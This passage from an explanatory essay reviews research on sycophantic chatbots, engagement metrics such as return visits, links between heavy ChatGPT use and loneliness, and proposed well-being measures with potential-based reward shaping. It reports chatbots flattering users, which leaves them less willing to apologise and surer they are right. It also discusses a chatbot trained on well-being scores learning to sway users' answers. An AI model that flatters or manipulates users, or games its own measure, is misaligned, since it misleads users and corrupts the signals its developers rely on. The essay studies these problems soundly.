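A developer who compared these replies on rated quality or users' intention to return would have chosen the sycophantic version every time. The effect also appeared in the messages participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of those who received the critical version, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who received the sycophantic one.

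The first experiment also varied the reply's tone, but a warmer tone did not significantly change how participants judged the conflict. Correcting a proxy for its bias towards warmth, as a developer might with P[Love], would therefore not remove this kind of sycophancy. The second experiment varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written the reply. Those who believed it was an AI trusted the writer less and rated the reply lower, but the reply influenced them just as much. A low rating therefore does not show that a reply had little effect.

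The comparison cannot separate the effect of support from the effect of criticism, because the non-sycophantic version disapproved of the user's actions. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral version because participants often read neutral replies as approval.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did use a neutral chatbot as the comparison in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. In a study of 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot neither made participants blame the other person more nor made them less likely to consider that person's view. Cheng and colleagues used different measures, but the result suggests that criticism accounted for some of the difference in the earlier experiments.

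It is also hard to tell whether being less willing to apologise is bad for someone without knowing who was at fault. Reddit users had judged this for the imagined conflicts, but not for the real ones. Some participants in the real conflicts may have been right, and the critical chatbot could have given them the worse advice.

### Three weeks of flattery

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week study, long enough to see whether people would tire of flattery. They randomly assigned 1,364 participants to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day.

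Participants who used the sycophantic chatbot consistently felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards than those who used the neutral one. The feeling of being understood grew over the three weeks, while the other ratings stayed flat or declined slightly. A longer A/B test might therefore not have counted against a flattering model such as HH.

By the end, participants who used the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their social interactions with real people than those who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation). Yet the sycophantic chatbot did better on the ratings a company could collect during conversations. Because participants were randomly assigned, this is stronger evidence that the two measures favour different chatbots than a correlation in usage data would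 be.

The evidence for the reversal is still thin. The researchers had preregistered social satisfaction only as an exploratory measure, and several other measures showed no significant difference, including time spent with other people, intellectual humility and feeling understood by others. With this many measures, one modest difference could be chance, although the reported p-value of 0.022 includes a correction for multiple tests.

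In a separate study, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the sycophantic chatbot. They tended to say it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one more often said it gave the most objective advice. Selecting the most popular version for release would give everyone the sycophantic chatbot, including the 45 per cent who chose another style.

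### Heavy use and loneliness

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab examined engagement in two studies from 2025. In one of them, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

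None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on any outcome, according to the later version of the trial's abstract. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), an earlier joint summary with MIT, had described mixed effects of conversation type and voice.

This null result has limits. Everyone used a chatbot, so the trial can't compare using one with not using one. With about 327 people in each mode, it had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.22 standard deviations between two modes, or a somewhat smaller one after adjusting for people's starting scores. It could easily have missed an effect as small as the one Ibrahim and colleagues found. Participants also averaged only about five minutes a day with the chatbot.

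Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whatever condition they were in. Fang and colleagues did not assign the amount of use, so heavy use could have made people lonelier, lonely people could have turned to the chatbot more, or something else, such as a breakup during the month, could have caused both.

Adjusting for people's initial loneliness doesn't settle whether chatbot use makes them lonelier, because questionnaires measure loneliness imprecisely. Suppose that nobody's loneliness changes, that 80 per cent of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people, and that true loneliness and use have a correlation of 0.3. Among people with the same starting score, heavier users would still actually be slightly lonelier on average. An analysis of 981 people would typically find a statistically significant link between use and final loneliness, even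 though the chatbot had no effect.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025) reports the companion study of ordinary users. The researchers used automated classifiers to look for emotional content in more than 3 million conversations, and collected 4,076 survey responses. They defined heavy users as people who, on at least one day, ranked among the top 1,000 users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode by messages sent.

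Emotional conversations were rare overall. Even among heavy users, they made up a large share of use for only a small group. Very high use was again associated with more signs of dependence. An average over all users can therefore look good even when a few users are doing badly. The survey included only people who chose to answer it, and heavy users' answers differed only slightly from those of ordinary users.

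*Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained use of AI companions predicts lower well-being through reduced contact with people. But in Ibrahim and colleagues' randomised study, sycophancy didn't reduce the time participants spent with others. That study lasted only three weeks and compared chatbot styles, so both findings could be right.

Whichever explanation is right, a high message count is poor evidence that a particular person is doing well. The direction of causation matters more when the metric is used to judge a new model. A model that increases use would be expected to make people worse off only if heavy use causes harm. If lonely people seek out the chatbot and it comforts them, a model that they use more could even be an improvement.

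### The case for following users' choices

OpenAI treats return visits as a sign of usefulness. Returning takes some effort, and users do it after they have had experience with earlier advice, so return visits should be more informative than a reaction given seconds after a reply. Users also know far more about their own lives than a developer does, so a company that decides a popular chatbot is bad for people may be imposing its own idea of a good life.

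Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that users' ratings may reflect a lasting wish to defer to the chatbot. Deferring can be reasonable. For example, a tenant who sends a letter the chatbot wrote without reading it may care only about getting the boiler fixed.

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, acknowledge that making long-term well-being a main objective could produce assistants that feel intrusive or moralising, and that users might abandon them. Complaints that GPT-5 was cold suggest this risk is real. Anderson and colleagues therefore propose an optional mode for personal advice and would keep ordinary preference training elsewhere. Users could choose whether the chatbot carries out requests, thinks a problem through with them or challenges them, and could overrule it at any time. The researchers concede that defaults and labels would still steer people.

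A company can respect users' choices without treating return visits as proof of benefit. It can let people choose an agreeable chatbot without training its default model to maximise how often they return. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues count against training for return visits, because the agreeable version made people both less willing to repair a relationship and more likely to come back. The experiments don't show that anyone should stop an informed adult from choosing that version.

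### Follow-ups and well-being scales

Anderson and colleagues propose asking users who opt in how things turned out days or weeks after a conversation. The questions could cover regret, progress towards goals, or the particular decision the user had faced. For larger studies, they suggest established questionnaires. The Satisfaction with Life Scale asks people how far they agree with five statements about their life as a whole, and the PERMA Profiler covers positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. Developers would first use these measures for evaluation, and for training only where researchers had validated them.

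A large company could use a life satisfaction scale to decide whether to release a new model. If the new model raised life satisfaction by 0.02 standard deviations, an A/B test would need about 39,000 responses per version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. At a response rate of 5 per cent, the company would have to invite nearly 800,000 users per version. The scale would not work as a reward for individual replies, because help with one letter to a landlord has almost no effect on how someone rates their whole life.

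To get a usable training signal, Anderson and colleagues suggest a model that predicts a conversation's eventual outcome from the part that has already taken place. Write Φ for this prediction. In a technique called potential-based shaping, each step earns the change in the prediction:

extra reward = Φ(after the step) − Φ(before the step).

Over a whole conversation, these changes in the prediction add up to the last prediction minus the first. If the developer sets the last prediction to zero and adds the real outcome, the total reward is the real outcome minus the first prediction. A reply that the predictor overrates gains reward at once but loses it later. The chatbot's replies can't affect the first prediction, so the predictor's errors don't change which policy is best.

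This protection depends on measuring the real outcome. If most users never answer the follow-up and the developer fills the gaps with predictions, the chatbot can again earn reward for conversations that merely resemble successful ones. P[Love] had the same weakness, though it predicted hearts rather than well-being.

Missing answers can bias results even in evaluation. Suppose a new version lowers the satisfaction of 10 per cent of users by one point and leaves everyone else unchanged. The true average falls by 0.1. If half of the people it harmed stop responding to follow-ups, the measured average falls by only about 0.05. Anderson and colleagues accept that follow-ups can be sparse and biased, and that collecting them threatens privacy. They reply that companies already optimise for engagement, and that this also shapes users' lives without anyone auditing it.

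A more basic problem is that a chatbot can change how people answer the questions. It can reduce regret by helping someone make a better decision or by persuading them that a bad one was right. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues became more convinced that they were in the right after a single conversation, and Claude users who had adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations highly. Psychologists validated the well-being scales on people whose answers no system was being trained to improve, so a high score could come to mean something different once a chatbot is trained to raise it.

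Outcomes that someone else can check are harder to exaggerate. For example, another person can check whether a tenant's boiler works, and a friend can report whether someone apologized. But each of these outcomes covers only a narrow part of a person's interests, and asking friends raises further privacy problems.

Anderson and colleagues don't test whether their measures stay valid when a chatbot is trained to optimise them. A direct test would be to train one chatbot on follow-up scores and another on immediate ratings, randomly assign people to use one or the other for several months, and compare the participants' own answers with reports from people who know them. If training had mainly taught the first chatbot to influence how users answer the questionnaire, its users' scores would rise, but people who know them wouldn't report any improvement.
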